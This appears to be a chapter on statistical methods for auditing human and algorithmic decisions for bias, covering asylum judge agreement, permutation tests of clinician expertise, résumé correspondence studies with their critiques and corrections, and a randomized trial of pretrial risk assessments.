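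Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, try to estimate from such records how often two US immigration judges would agree on asylum decisions. The immigration courts have had a reputation for arbitrariness since *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, which found that 23 Los Angeles judges granted asylum to between 9% and 81% of their Chinese applicants. Auerbach and Sobel object that judges who serve at different times, or who hear more cases involving children, do not have comparable caseloads. They also object to treating a difference in grant rates as a measure of disagreement, because two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none.

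They therefore measure disparity and agreement separately. For each case, they estimate the probability that the assigned judge would grant asylum and the probability that a colleague would, given the applicant's nationality and language, the timing of the application and other recorded features. The colleague is chosen at random from the judges who held hearings on the same day. D₁ is a judge's average difference from colleagues, in which positive and negative differences can cancel out. D₃ is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A judge who is 20 percentage points more likely than colleagues to grant asylum in half the cases and 20 points less likely in the other half has a D₁ of zero and a D₃ of 20 points.

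These probabilities only partially identify agreement. If one judge would grant a certain kind of case with probability p and the other with probability q, then

|p + q − 1| ≤ probability of agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

With p = 60% and q = 40%, two judges might agree on anywhere from none to 80% of the cases. They would agree on none only if they reacted in opposite ways to the evidence that the record omits, with one judge granting exactly the cases that the other refuses. Auerbach and Sobel think this unrealistic. If convincing testimony makes both judges more likely to grant asylum, agreement must be at least as high as for two independent decisions, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 48% here. They then calculate what agreement would be if the unrecorded evidence made the judges' decisions move together α times as much as the recorded features do.

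Their data cover 92,218 applications, filed between May 2007 and September 2014, in the 16 busiest courts. New York's judges granted 55.8% of applications, and the average D₃ was 21 percentage points. West Los Angeles judges granted only 8.8%, and the average D₃ was 5.8 points. Among the 20 New York judges with the most cases, three had grant rates at least 22 points below the court's overall rate, and four had rates at least 22 points above it. Most of the others had a D₁ of only about 4 points but a D₃ of about 18. They may have been stricter than their colleagues on some kinds of case and more generous on others, or they may have been compared with a strict colleague in some cases and a generous one in others.

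The range for agreement across all 16 courts depends on what one assumes about the missing evidence.

| Assumption about evidence missing from the record | Cases on which two judges would agree |
|---|---|
| Judges react to it in opposite ways, as far as their grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| It does not make their decisions move together (α = 0) | 73% |
| It matters as much as the recorded features (α = 1) | 78.2% |
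| It matters three times as much (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Judges agree as often as their grant rates allow | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel prefer the figure of 78.2% agreement because the record has no information about the merits of individual claims. This is slightly more agreement than if seven out of eight judges would decide each case the same way. They conclude that earlier condemnation of the courts is largely unsubstantiated.

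The figures are also consistent with a less favourable conclusion. If judges agree on 78.2% of cases, changing the judge would still change the result for more than one applicant in five. In New York, agreement is only about 60% if judges are assumed to share no reaction to missing evidence. On the same assumption, agreement in West Los Angeles is above 80%, largely because few applicants there win. Two judges who each granted a random 8.8% of cases would agree on 84% of all cases, yet each would refuse 91% of the applicants the other accepted. The study also counts every case that did not end in a grant as the same decision. Judges formally denied asylum in only 10.3% of cases, while about 60% ended in some other way, such as withdrawal or administrative closure, so two judges can count as agreeing even if neither rejected the applicant's claim.

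Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing judges with their peers cannot detect discrimination that all the judges share. Their estimates also do not measure whether judges grant asylum to the right people, because the courts never learn who would have suffered persecution at home.

### Testing whether decisions contain extra information

Where outcomes become known, an auditor can test whether the unexplained variation in decisions predicts them. Comparing the human's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't answer this question, as Alur and colleagues show with a simple model. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and random noise. An expert sees only whether X and U are positive or negative, and adds some noise to the forecast. An algorithm that uses the exact value of X can easily be more accurate than this expert, but the expert's forecast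 still contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the expert contributes nothing of this kind. In symbols,

Y ⊥ D | X,

which means that Y and D are statistically independent among people with the same record. In the hospital study described earlier, D = 1 means that a doctor admitted the patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient had an adverse outcome. Under the null hypothesis, admitted patients are no more likely to have an adverse outcome than discharged patients with the same record. The test then has five steps.

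1. Sort the patients into pairs whose records are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Calculate the doctors' loss, for example the share of patients whom they admitted needlessly or discharged wrongly.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision that the other one received.
4. Calculate the loss for this shuffled set of decisions, and repeat the shuffling many times.
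5. Find the share of shuffled sets with a loss at least as low as the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real decisions are one more shuffle and should do no better than the others. A very small p-value means the doctors would be very unlikely to match decisions to patients this well by luck.

Most pairs do not affect the result. A swap changes the loss only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. If the doctors got such a pair right, the swap produces one wrong discharge and one needless admission. This increases the loss however one weighs the two kinds of mistake, so the test does not require agreement about how serious each one is.

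The hospital study covered 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and about 42% had such an outcome. In the 1,000 pairs described earlier, 44 swaps mattered, 42 of them in the doctors' favour, and the p-value was below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, six swaps mattered, five of them in the doctors' favour, and the p-value was 0.061. An audit of people who nearly always make the same decision therefore needs many cases.

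Using nearly all the patients gave 1,808 pairs, 265 of which were not quite identical. The result was the same (66 swaps against 4), but imperfect pairs weaken the guarantee behind the p-value. Suppose that, because of small differences in the records, the chance of seeing the decisions one way round rather than the other is up to ε away from one half. Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm, at a chosen threshold a, is then at most

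a + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1),

where L is the number of pairs and K the number of shuffles. With identical pairs ε is zero and the middle part disappears. With 1,000 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, it allows for a false alarm rate of 63%. This is a worst case, but it shows why the test suits short records better than long ones, in which close matches are rare.

An auditor can also pair cases on the algorithm's score alone, which tests whether the human adds anything to that particular algorithm. If the human does, they may only be using facts in the file that the algorithm ignores.

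Another weakness of the hospital result is that the method does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome, a limitation Alur and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. Being in hospital might make an urgent procedure more likely, if only because a specialist is there to order one. Admitted patients would then have more "adverse outcomes" than similar patients at home, even if the emergency doctors had no extra information. Admission might also prevent a death, which would have the opposite effect.

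### Information that would not change the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that audits of this kind measure the wrong thing for an organisation deciding whether to keep humans involved. A doctor may have information that the model lacks, but that information is useful only if it changes what should be done.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an X-ray shows a certain condition, and a radiologist's reading raises it to 45%. If the hospital flags a patient only when the chance exceeds 50%, the reading has improved the prediction and changed nothing. Shah and colleagues measure the difference with what they call boundary regret:

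boundary regret = best expected reward at the updated probability − expected reward, at that probability, of keeping the model's action.

This quantity is zero unless the human's information moves the probability across the boundary between two actions. A computer-checked proof shows that its average over the things the human might say equals the value of consulting the human.

Boundary regret also depends on the rewards. Suppose the reading raises the chance from 30% to 70%, and a correct decision earns 1 point while a mistake earns nothing. Flagging the patient then has an expected reward of 0.7 and clearing them 0.3, so following the model's advice to clear has a regret of 0.4. If correctly flagging a sick patient earns 5 points instead, the boundary for flagging drops from one-half to one-sixth. The model would already have flagged this patient at 30%, so the reading doesn't change the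 decision and has no value. If only correctly clearing a healthy patient earns 5 points, the boundary rises to five-sixths, and even 70% is too low to change the advice.

Shah and colleagues tested these three reward schemes on 500 chest X-rays, using a standard image classifier, five radiologists and five conditions. That gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each combination, they calculated how much the radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction for each image, and how much boundary regret it produced.

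| Points for correctly clearing / correctly flagging | Flag if the chance exceeds | Average correlation between better prediction and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| 1 / 5 | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| 5 / 1 | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. The images, radiologists and model were the same throughout. With equal rewards, more informative readings usually had more value, and the correlation was positive in all 25 combinations. With the boundary at five-sixths, 18 of the 25 combinations had no boundary regret for any image, so the correlation of −0.11 comes from only the other seven.

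The distinction matters in practice when people can't review every case. With equal rewards and enough time to review a fifth of the cases, selecting them by expected boundary regret gained 0.16 points per case over using the model alone, while selecting those where the radiologist was likely to be most informative gained 0.09. With the boundary at five-sixths, no realistic selection method gained more than about 0.003.

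This is a fair correction to how people might use the test by Alur and colleagues, but it doesn't overturn the hospital result. The doctors' extra knowledge did reach their decisions, and shuffling those decisions would have done harm however the hospital weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The test doesn't show whether the doctors improved on the best rule that uses the score alone. If missing a serious bleed is so harmful that the hospital should admit almost everyone, knowing that a patient takes blood thinners will rarely change the right decision. Shah and colleagues also measure only potential value, which a hospital gains only if its staff report what they see and act on the updated probability.

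### Why informative decisions can still be biased

In the earlier example of a double standard, the lender's officers reject applicants flagged for a missing document, but they also reject 100 unflagged applicants in group B. If the flag predicts default, and the auditor somehow knows whether each applicant would have repaid a loan, the test will show that the officers' decisions carry information in both groups. The 100 extra rejections weaken the association a little but do not remove it. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence that some of the variation in decisions reflects knowledge, but the rest could reflect any amount of prejudice.

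Prejudice can even look like expertise on this test. Suppose the record omits group, and people in group B default more often than people in group A with the same file, perhaps because they have less savings. An officer who knows only each applicant's group, and rejects more of group B, will make decisions that predict default. Pairing applicants only with members of their own group removes this problem. It also lets the auditor see whether officers are better informed about one group than the other, in which case the less familiar group would bear more of the mistakes.

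A large p-value isn't reassuring either. An officer who rejects applicants for an accent unrelated to repayment adds no information, and neither does an officer who is tired. The test separates variation that predicts the outcome from variation that doesn't, and both kinds can be discriminatory.

Boundary regret has a similar gap, because its calculation takes the rewards as given. If the reward scheme assigns only a small penalty to wrongly rejecting an applicant, having a human look again at rejections will appear to have little value. Shah and colleagues warn that with a mistaken or contested scheme, their method would send too few cases from some populations to human review, and they recommend checking which groups lose review as a result. For instance, if most of group B's scores are far below the cut-off, a human reader will seldom move one across it, and errors in those scores will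 go uncorrected.

The lender, though, can't run this test, because it depends on pairs in which officers approved one applicant and rejected the other, and the lender never learns whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. Pairs with two approvals have complete outcomes, but swapping two identical decisions changes nothing. This problem, known as selective labels, rules out every useful pair, however many applications the lender has on file. A log of overrides also lacks repayment outcomes wherever the override is a rejection.

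The hospital study largely avoided this problem because its researchers could see what happened to patients after discharge as well as after admission. The X-ray study avoided it by treating the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, but this meant that any mistake most of them shared counted as correct. Lenders and courts can't do either, but they can sometimes use random assignment of cases to officers, since a lenient officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would have turned down.

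## Experiments with matched applications

An auditor who worries about what a decision-maker learned in an interview can avoid the problem with a correspondence study, in which researchers send employers or landlords written applications from fictitious people. The researchers randomly choose which applications carry a name or other sign that suggests membership of a particular group.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious applications. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

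Earlier researchers often sent trained testers to apply in person. According to Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that the trainers in one prominent set of studies had told testers how pervasive discrimination was. The testers might then have behaved in ways that produced the expected result, which cannot happen when the applicants exist only on paper.

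### What random names can measure

Employers' responses to matched applications are partly random, since a recruiter may be in a hurry when one arrives or may already have enough candidates. Because the researchers assign names at random, these factors affect both groups equally on average. Let p_w be the probability that an employer calls back an application with a white-sounding name, and p_b the probability with a Black-sounding name. The experiment identifies the average of p_w − p_b over the jobs and résumés in the study, which Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated at 3.2 percentage points. This average directly measures bias in the sense of unequal treatment of people who differ only in group, and estimating it requires no theory of how employers decide.

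The gap does not distinguish prejudice from beliefs about productivity, though Neumark notes that US law forbids employers from acting on either. A single average can also hide large differences between jobs.

Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The applicants were fictitious new graduates with names such as Jack Schwartz, Darius Jackson and Gabriela Lopez. In management jobs, the callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men, compared with 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. A Black man looking for a management job would have to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man gets from five.

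The researchers also assigned credentials at random. Two of them, a sales internship and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills, made callbacks considerably more likely. In jobs that employers can screen with tests, certificates and other checkable criteria, the credentials narrowed the callback gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, enough to close it, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs where screening depends more on subjective judgement, the credentials did not narrow the gap. The researchers randomized the names and credentials but not the kind of job, so the difference between jobs could have other causes.

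Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which employers judge minority applicants less accurately when they rely on impressions. The most serious criticism of correspondence studies is based on a similar inequality in uncertainty.

### The Heckman-Siegelman critique

Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose perceived productivity exceeds a bar, c. The résumé shows qualifications X, and each unit of them adds β to perceived productivity. If the employer penalises the minority group, a negative number γ enters the sum for its members, while γ is zero for the majority. The part of productivity that the résumé does not show averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation, σ, may differ between them. Neumark writes the callback probability as

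Pr(D = 1) = Φ((βX + γ − c)/σ),

which is the earlier formula for misread loan applications with the margin split into its parts. He acknowledges that employers who see only identical résumés should all make the same decision, so the formula needs some source of randomness. Employers may differ in how much the hidden qualities matter to them, or they may make varying guesses about them.

Heckman and Siegelman showed that callback rates can differ by race even if employers apply the same bar to everyone and the penalty for Black applicants, γ, is zero. This can happen, for example, if the standard deviation of the characteristics researchers don't observe, σ, is 1.25 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

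| Résumé relative to the bar (βX − c) | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 21% | 16% |
| +1 | 79% | 84% |

As with the misread loan applications, a larger spread helps applicants below the bar and harms those above it. Researchers who used only weaker résumés would conclude that employers discriminate against Black applicants, and those who used only stronger ones would conclude the opposite.

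Unequal spread can also hide a real penalty. If employers deducted 0.2 from Black applicants' perceived productivity, both groups would have a callback rate of 79% with the stronger résumé. With the weaker one, the rates would be 21% for white applicants and 12% for Black applicants.

Neumark regards a gap caused by unequal spread as an artefact of the study, because the résumés researchers use vary less than real applicants do. If half of real applicants were at −1, below the employer's bar, and half at +1, above it, employers would call back 50% of each group. But this depends on where the bar is relative to the applicants. If three-quarters of applicants were at −1, employers would call back 36% of one group and 33% of the other, so the gap would exist outside the experiment too. In a market where employers call back about one applicant in ten, most applicants are probably below the bar.

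The critique also doesn't invalidate the measured difference in callback rates. In the example, a Black applicant with the weaker résumé has a 16% chance of a callback, compared with 21% for a white applicant with the same résumé. An auditor can use this difference to judge whether identical files get equal treatment, but not whether employers penalise Black applicants or what would happen with other résumés. If Braun and colleagues are right about why management jobs have large gaps, adjusting for unequal spread would remove some of what they consider discrimination.

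### Neumark's correction

Researchers can estimate the spread, σ, if a study includes résumés of different quality. In the example without a penalty, converting callback rates into positions on the normal curve gives −0.8 and 0.8 for white applicants, a rise of 1.6 between the weaker and stronger résumé. For Black applicants, the positions are −1 and 1, a rise of 2. If the better résumé adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups, only σ can explain the larger rise for Black applicants, so their σ must be 1.6/2 = 0.8 times that of white applicants.

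Multiplying the Black applicants' positions by 0.8 puts both groups on the same scale. The results are −0.8 and 0.8, the same as for white applicants, so there is no penalty. With the penalty of 0.2, the Black applicants' positions would have been −1.2 and 0.8, and multiplying by 0.8 would give −0.96 and 0.64. Both are 0.16 below the white applicants' positions, and this difference is the penalty in units of the white applicants' spread.

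The method assumes that employers apply a threshold, that the hidden part of productivity follows a normal distribution, and that at least some qualifications have the same effect on perceived productivity in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because employers might value a degree less when the applicant is Black, or discriminate only against highly educated Black applicants. Researchers can partly check this assumption if the applications vary in several qualifications, because a difference in spread should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumption, since employers might discount all of a group's qualifications equally.

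Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, which included weaker and stronger résumés. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. He interprets smaller effects like this as a sign that the spread is larger for Black applicants, and estimates that it is 15% to 37% larger. If most of the résumés were below employers' bars, a larger spread would have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the penalty. Correcting for this raises the estimated effect of race from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6.

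This is weak evidence that the original study understated discrimination. The two groups' spreads do not differ significantly, and the correction increases the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4 points, so only one of the four main estimates is significant at the 5% level. The data also fit another explanation, that employers paid less attention to Black applicants' qualifications. That would also be discrimination, but it would appear in this method as a difference in spread.

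In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten earlier studies that had suitable data. All 13 estimates from the six labour-market studies indicated discrimination before the correction, but only six did afterwards, one of them only at the 10% significance level. The table shows five of the 13, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

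| Applicants | Effect on callbacks before | Effect after | Spread relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Malay rather than Chinese applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Pakistani applicants, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Black-sounding names, US | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

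Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is probably less robust than it seems. But some of the results they count as lost after the correction only became less precise. For example, the estimate for Pakistani applicants barely changed, but its standard error grew almost ninefold. The Malaysian reversal depends on hidden qualities varying only a ninth as much among Malay applicants as among Chinese ones, which is hard to believe and may mean that the model does not fit the data. All seven housing estimates survived the correction, perhaps because landlords care mainly about the ability to pay, which an application can show fairly well.

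### How many applicants the label harmed

Even a perfectly measured gap in callback rates doesn't show how many people lost a callback because of their group. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, a later version of *Audits as Evidence*, say that an employer discriminates against a particular application if it would have decided differently under the other name. Nobody can observe both decisions, even by sending the same résumé twice under different names, because the employer might respond differently the second time for unrelated reasons.

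Suppose employers call back 80% of applications with the favoured name and 70% of those with the minority name. Every application is one of four types, and the following two mixes both produce these rates.

| The application would get a callback | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Under either name | 70% | 50% |
| Only under the favoured name | 10% | 30% |
| Only under the minority name | 0% | 20% |
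| Under neither name | 20% | 0% |

At least 10% of applications would succeed only under the favoured name, because the success rates differ by 10 points. The share cannot exceed 30%, because only 30% of applications fail under the minority name. Employers therefore rejected between a third and all of the unsuccessful minority applicants because of the name, so the experiment only partially identifies the harm.

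The range is wide because the label might help some applicants while harming others. If it never helped a minority applicant, exactly 10% of applications would succeed only under the favoured name, or one in three of those rejected under the minority name. If each decision were an independent draw with the same two probabilities for everyone, the share would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The callback rates alone cannot show which assumption is right.

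### The desert decision rule

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, make assumptions strong enough to give a single answer. They define an applicant's "desert decision" as the decision the applicant deserves, given their abilities and efforts, and measure unfairness as the share of actual decisions that differ from it.

Nobody observes whether an applicant deserves a callback, so the method needs three main assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same qualifications, whether someone deserves a callback does not depend on race. The second is that employers never call back an undeserving Black applicant or reject a deserving white one. The third is that some recorded feature affects whether applicants deserve a callback but not how often employers make mistakes. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Zhang and colleagues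 use the original researchers' classification of each résumé as high or low quality as this feature. Employers did not see the classification.

Among applications that are otherwise alike, let t be the share that deserve a callback, a the share of deserving Black applicants whom employers reject, and b the share of undeserving white applicants whom they call back. Then

Black callback rate = t(1 − a),

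white callback rate = t + (1 − t)b.

High-quality résumés give one such pair of equations, and low-quality résumés give another. The value of t differs between the pairs, but a and b are the same, so the four callback rates determine the four unknowns (a, b and the two values of t).

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61% of decisions were unfair, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. This estimate adds less new information than it seems to, because it is half of the original gap of 3.2 points. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a gap of ta + (1 − t)b, which is the rate of unfair decisions among Black applicants plus the rate among white applicants. Half of the applications carried each kind of name, so the overall rate is the average of these two rates, or half the gap.

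The method adds an estimate of where the unfairness occurred. It attributes most of the gap to the rejection of deserving Black applicants rather than to favouritism towards white ones. The estimated rejection rate, a, is close to zero for most kinds of application, but about 60% for a cluster of roughly 100 to 200 applications, nearly all for sales representative jobs. The method also yields a screening rule based on how deserving it estimates applicants to be. A standard model trained on the actual callbacks, with access to the names, would reject 65% of the Black applicants whom this rule selects.

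These results depend on their assumptions. The one-way assumption rules out applicants who would succeed only under a Black-sounding name, so the estimated harm is the lowest that the callback rates allow. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no evidence of reverse discrimination, but an average does not rule it out at individual employers. In simulations where employers broke the one-way rule 10% of the time, 95% intervals contained the true rate of unfairness only about 84% of the time. The applicants were also fictitious, so nobody can check whether they deserved a callback by seeing how they performed at work.

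### Finding the employers that discriminate

Sending several applications to each job lets researchers study differences between employers. Suppose an experiment finds an average callback rate of 50%. If every employer called back half of its applicants at random, two applications to the same job would both get callbacks 25% of the time. If half of the employers called back everyone and the other half called back no one, both would get callbacks 50% of the time. More generally, if a job calls back white applicants with probability p_w and Black applicants with probability p_b, the share of jobs that call back both of two white applicants is the average of p_w². With two applications from each group, Kline and Walters can estimate both the average of p_w − p_b and how much it varies between jobs.

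The calculation assumes that an employer's responses to different applications are independent draws from its own callback probabilities. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, employers stopped reading after the first good candidate. Kline and Walters looked for such effects in two experiments. In one, the racial mix of the other applications to a job made no significant difference to an applicant's chances of a callback. In the other, which sent eight applications to each job, the order of the callbacks was consistent with independence. They suspect that the assumption would fail if researchers sent many more applications to each job.

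Kline and Walters then calculated the smallest share of jobs in which employers must have discriminated to explain the results. When two white and two Black people apply for a job and the employer calls back two of them, both would be white one time in six if no employer discriminated. A higher frequency means that some employers discriminate. By combining evidence from all the callback patterns, Kline and Walters estimate that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 13% of the jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The minimum is 17% for a 2015 study of new graduates by John Nunley and colleagues, which covered 2,305 jobs. Employers in these studies discriminated little or not at all in most jobs, and heavily in a few.

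An average can also hide discrimination in both directions. In an experiment in Mexico City, women's callback rate was about 3 percentage points higher than men's. Kline and Walters estimate that employers discriminated against men in at least 19% of the jobs and against women in at least 9%.

The same approach gives the probability that a particular job discriminates. In the study of graduates, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85% of the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. That minimum is uncertain. They also fitted a simpler model to the same data, in which some employers discriminate heavily and the rest not at all, and it gave a probability of 62%.

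They use this model to estimate how well a regulator could target investigations. With four applications per job, a regulator who investigates only when discrimination is at least 80% likely would find almost no discriminating jobs. With ten, the regulator would find about 7.5% of them and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the jobs that don't discriminate. If 170 of every 1,000 jobs discriminate, as the model estimates, the regulator would catch about 13, miss about 157, and wrongly investigate fewer than two others. Giving the Black applicants better résumés than the white ones would raise the detection rate to about 10%.

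Researchers can collect more evidence about a company by testing many of its vacancies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) uses an experiment with about 84,000 applications, in which researchers sampled 125 entry-level vacancies from each large employer and tried to send four pairs of applications to each. They chose vacancies at different establishments to reduce the chance that one person handled several. A company's result therefore describes its average conduct across many recruiters, some of whom may not discriminate.

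### Repeating the decision with a language model

When a language model screens applications, an auditor can repeat the same decision as often as necessary. Suppose the model's answers vary from run to run, and the auditor submits one résumé 1,000 times under each of two names, starting afresh each time. If the model recommends a callback 800 times under one name and 700 times under the other, the gap for that résumé is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points. Nobody could measure this gap for a human recruiter, who would remember the résumé and whose mood would change between readings.

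Repeated queries can also narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose callback rates over a large set of résumés are again 80% and 70%. If the model always gives the same answer for a given résumé and name, the auditor can sort every résumé into one of the four types in the earlier table and count how many would succeed only under the favoured name. But if each résumé has an 80% chance under one name and a 70% chance under the other, the range remains 10% to 30%. Further queries would measure those chances more precisely, but would not show whether the model, having rejected an applicant in one run, would have accepted them in that same run under the other name.

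The auditor can also run the employer's real applications through the model with the names changed. This would show the gap between groups across the whole range of qualifications and avoid the problem of choosing invented résumés that are too weak or too strong. Other details in real applications can suggest a person's group, so changing only the name may understate the effect of group membership. The results apply only to the model version and instructions that the auditor tested.

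If a recruiter makes the final decision, the queries measure bias only in the advice. Measuring how the recruiter responds to it requires a different experiment.

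## Experiments that vary the algorithm's advice

An auditor can test how a recruiter or loan officer responds to an algorithm by randomly choosing which cases come with its advice. For example, a lender could run its model on every application but show the officer the recommendation for only a random half. Both halves would then contain a similar mix of applicants, even in traits missing from the record, such as a strong accent or a convincing explanation. If decisions differ between the halves by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference, whatever else the officers considered. Courts can use this design too, because a human still decides every case.

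### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised experiment with risk assessments at the first court appearance of people in custody after an arrest. Half of the eligible defendants received an assessment during the two-and-a-half-year experiment, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes it as the first randomised field trial of such assessments with real judges.

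The assessment is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses criminal history and age but not race or gender, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which led the trial. The PSA scores the risk that a released person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge or court commissioner can require cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit to get out, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Some people pay cash bail, so it does not always lead to jail. A signature bond is the favourable decision, D = 1, and Y = 1 means the person would commit a new crime if given a signature bond.

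The main analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025). It covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled, according to an earlier version of the analysis (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Because it covers only some of the enrolled cases, the team presents its results as an illustration of the method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported separately to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

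| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

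Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. An ordinary log of overrides would include only the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Without the 69.9% baseline, a reader might conclude from the log that the judge usually followed the PSA. The advice also barely affected how many people got a signature bond, which was 705 in each half of the trial.

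### Why the unknown errors cancel

More agreement with the PSA is an improvement only if the judge makes fewer mistakes. A judge can wrongly release someone, by giving a signature bond to a person who then commits a crime, or require unnecessary bail from a person who would have behaved without it. Court records show wrong releases, at least when they lead to an arrest, but they can't show unnecessary bail because of the selective labels problem.

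Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the fact that everyone who would behave either gets a signature bond or doesn't. So

Pr(D = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Y = 0) − Pr(D = 1, Y = 0).

The share of cases with unnecessary bail is the share of people who would behave if released, minus the share whom the judge correctly released. The first share is unknown, but the trial assigned people to its two halves at random, so it is the same in both apart from chance differences. It therefore cancels out when the auditor subtracts the rate of unnecessary bail in one half from the rate in the other.

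The following invented numbers show the calculation for 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it. In each half, the judge releases 750 people.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases (observed) | 190 | 170 | −20 |
| Correct releases (observed) | 560 | 580 | +20 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 700 people would behave | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Unnecessary bail, if 800 people would behave | 240 | 220 | −20 |

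The auditor can't tell whether the judge makes 330 mistakes without advice or 430. Either way, the advice prevents 40 of them. The change in the error rate is identified even though neither error rate is, and it equals

change in Pr(D = 1, Y = 1) − change in Pr(D = 1, Y = 0).

If unnecessary bail is ℓ times as bad as a wrong release, the auditor multiplies the second term by ℓ. To do this, the auditor scores each wrong release 1, each correct release −ℓ and each bail case 0, then compares the average scores of the two halves. The auditor doesn't need to assume anything about why the judge released some people and not others.

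An auditor can repeat the calculation for each racial group to see whether advice prevents more mistakes in one group than in another. This measures only how the advice affects the judge's errors, not whether the judge is biased. If the advice changed nothing, the result would be zero for every group, even if the judge already required unnecessary bail from Black defendants more often than from others.

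The result also does not provide the measure that Arnold and colleagues use, which compares release rates among people who would behave if released. In each group, the effect of advice on that rate is the change in correct releases divided by the share of the group who would behave. That share is unknown, and although it cancels in the subtraction, it remains in this division. The trial therefore identifies whether the advice raised or lowered the rate in each group, but it may not identify whether the gap between groups grew.

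### Accuracy and race

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect of the advice on wrong releases, unnecessary bail or the total error rate, either overall or among white defendants, non-white defendants, men or women. The best rule they found for when to show the PSA limited it to cases with high scores and a warning of violence, and would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

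They call the estimates relatively precise, but an auditor of bias would want more precision. If about a quarter of released defendants are arrested again, a simple comparison of total error rates in a trial of this size has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. The margin is about 10 points for white or non-white defendants alone, and about 14 for the difference between the effects on the two groups. Adjusting for recorded features, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, can narrow these margins somewhat, but the trial could still easily have missed advice that prevented 5 mistakes per 100 white defendants and caused 5 per 100 non-white defendants. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence that the PSA affected both groups equally.

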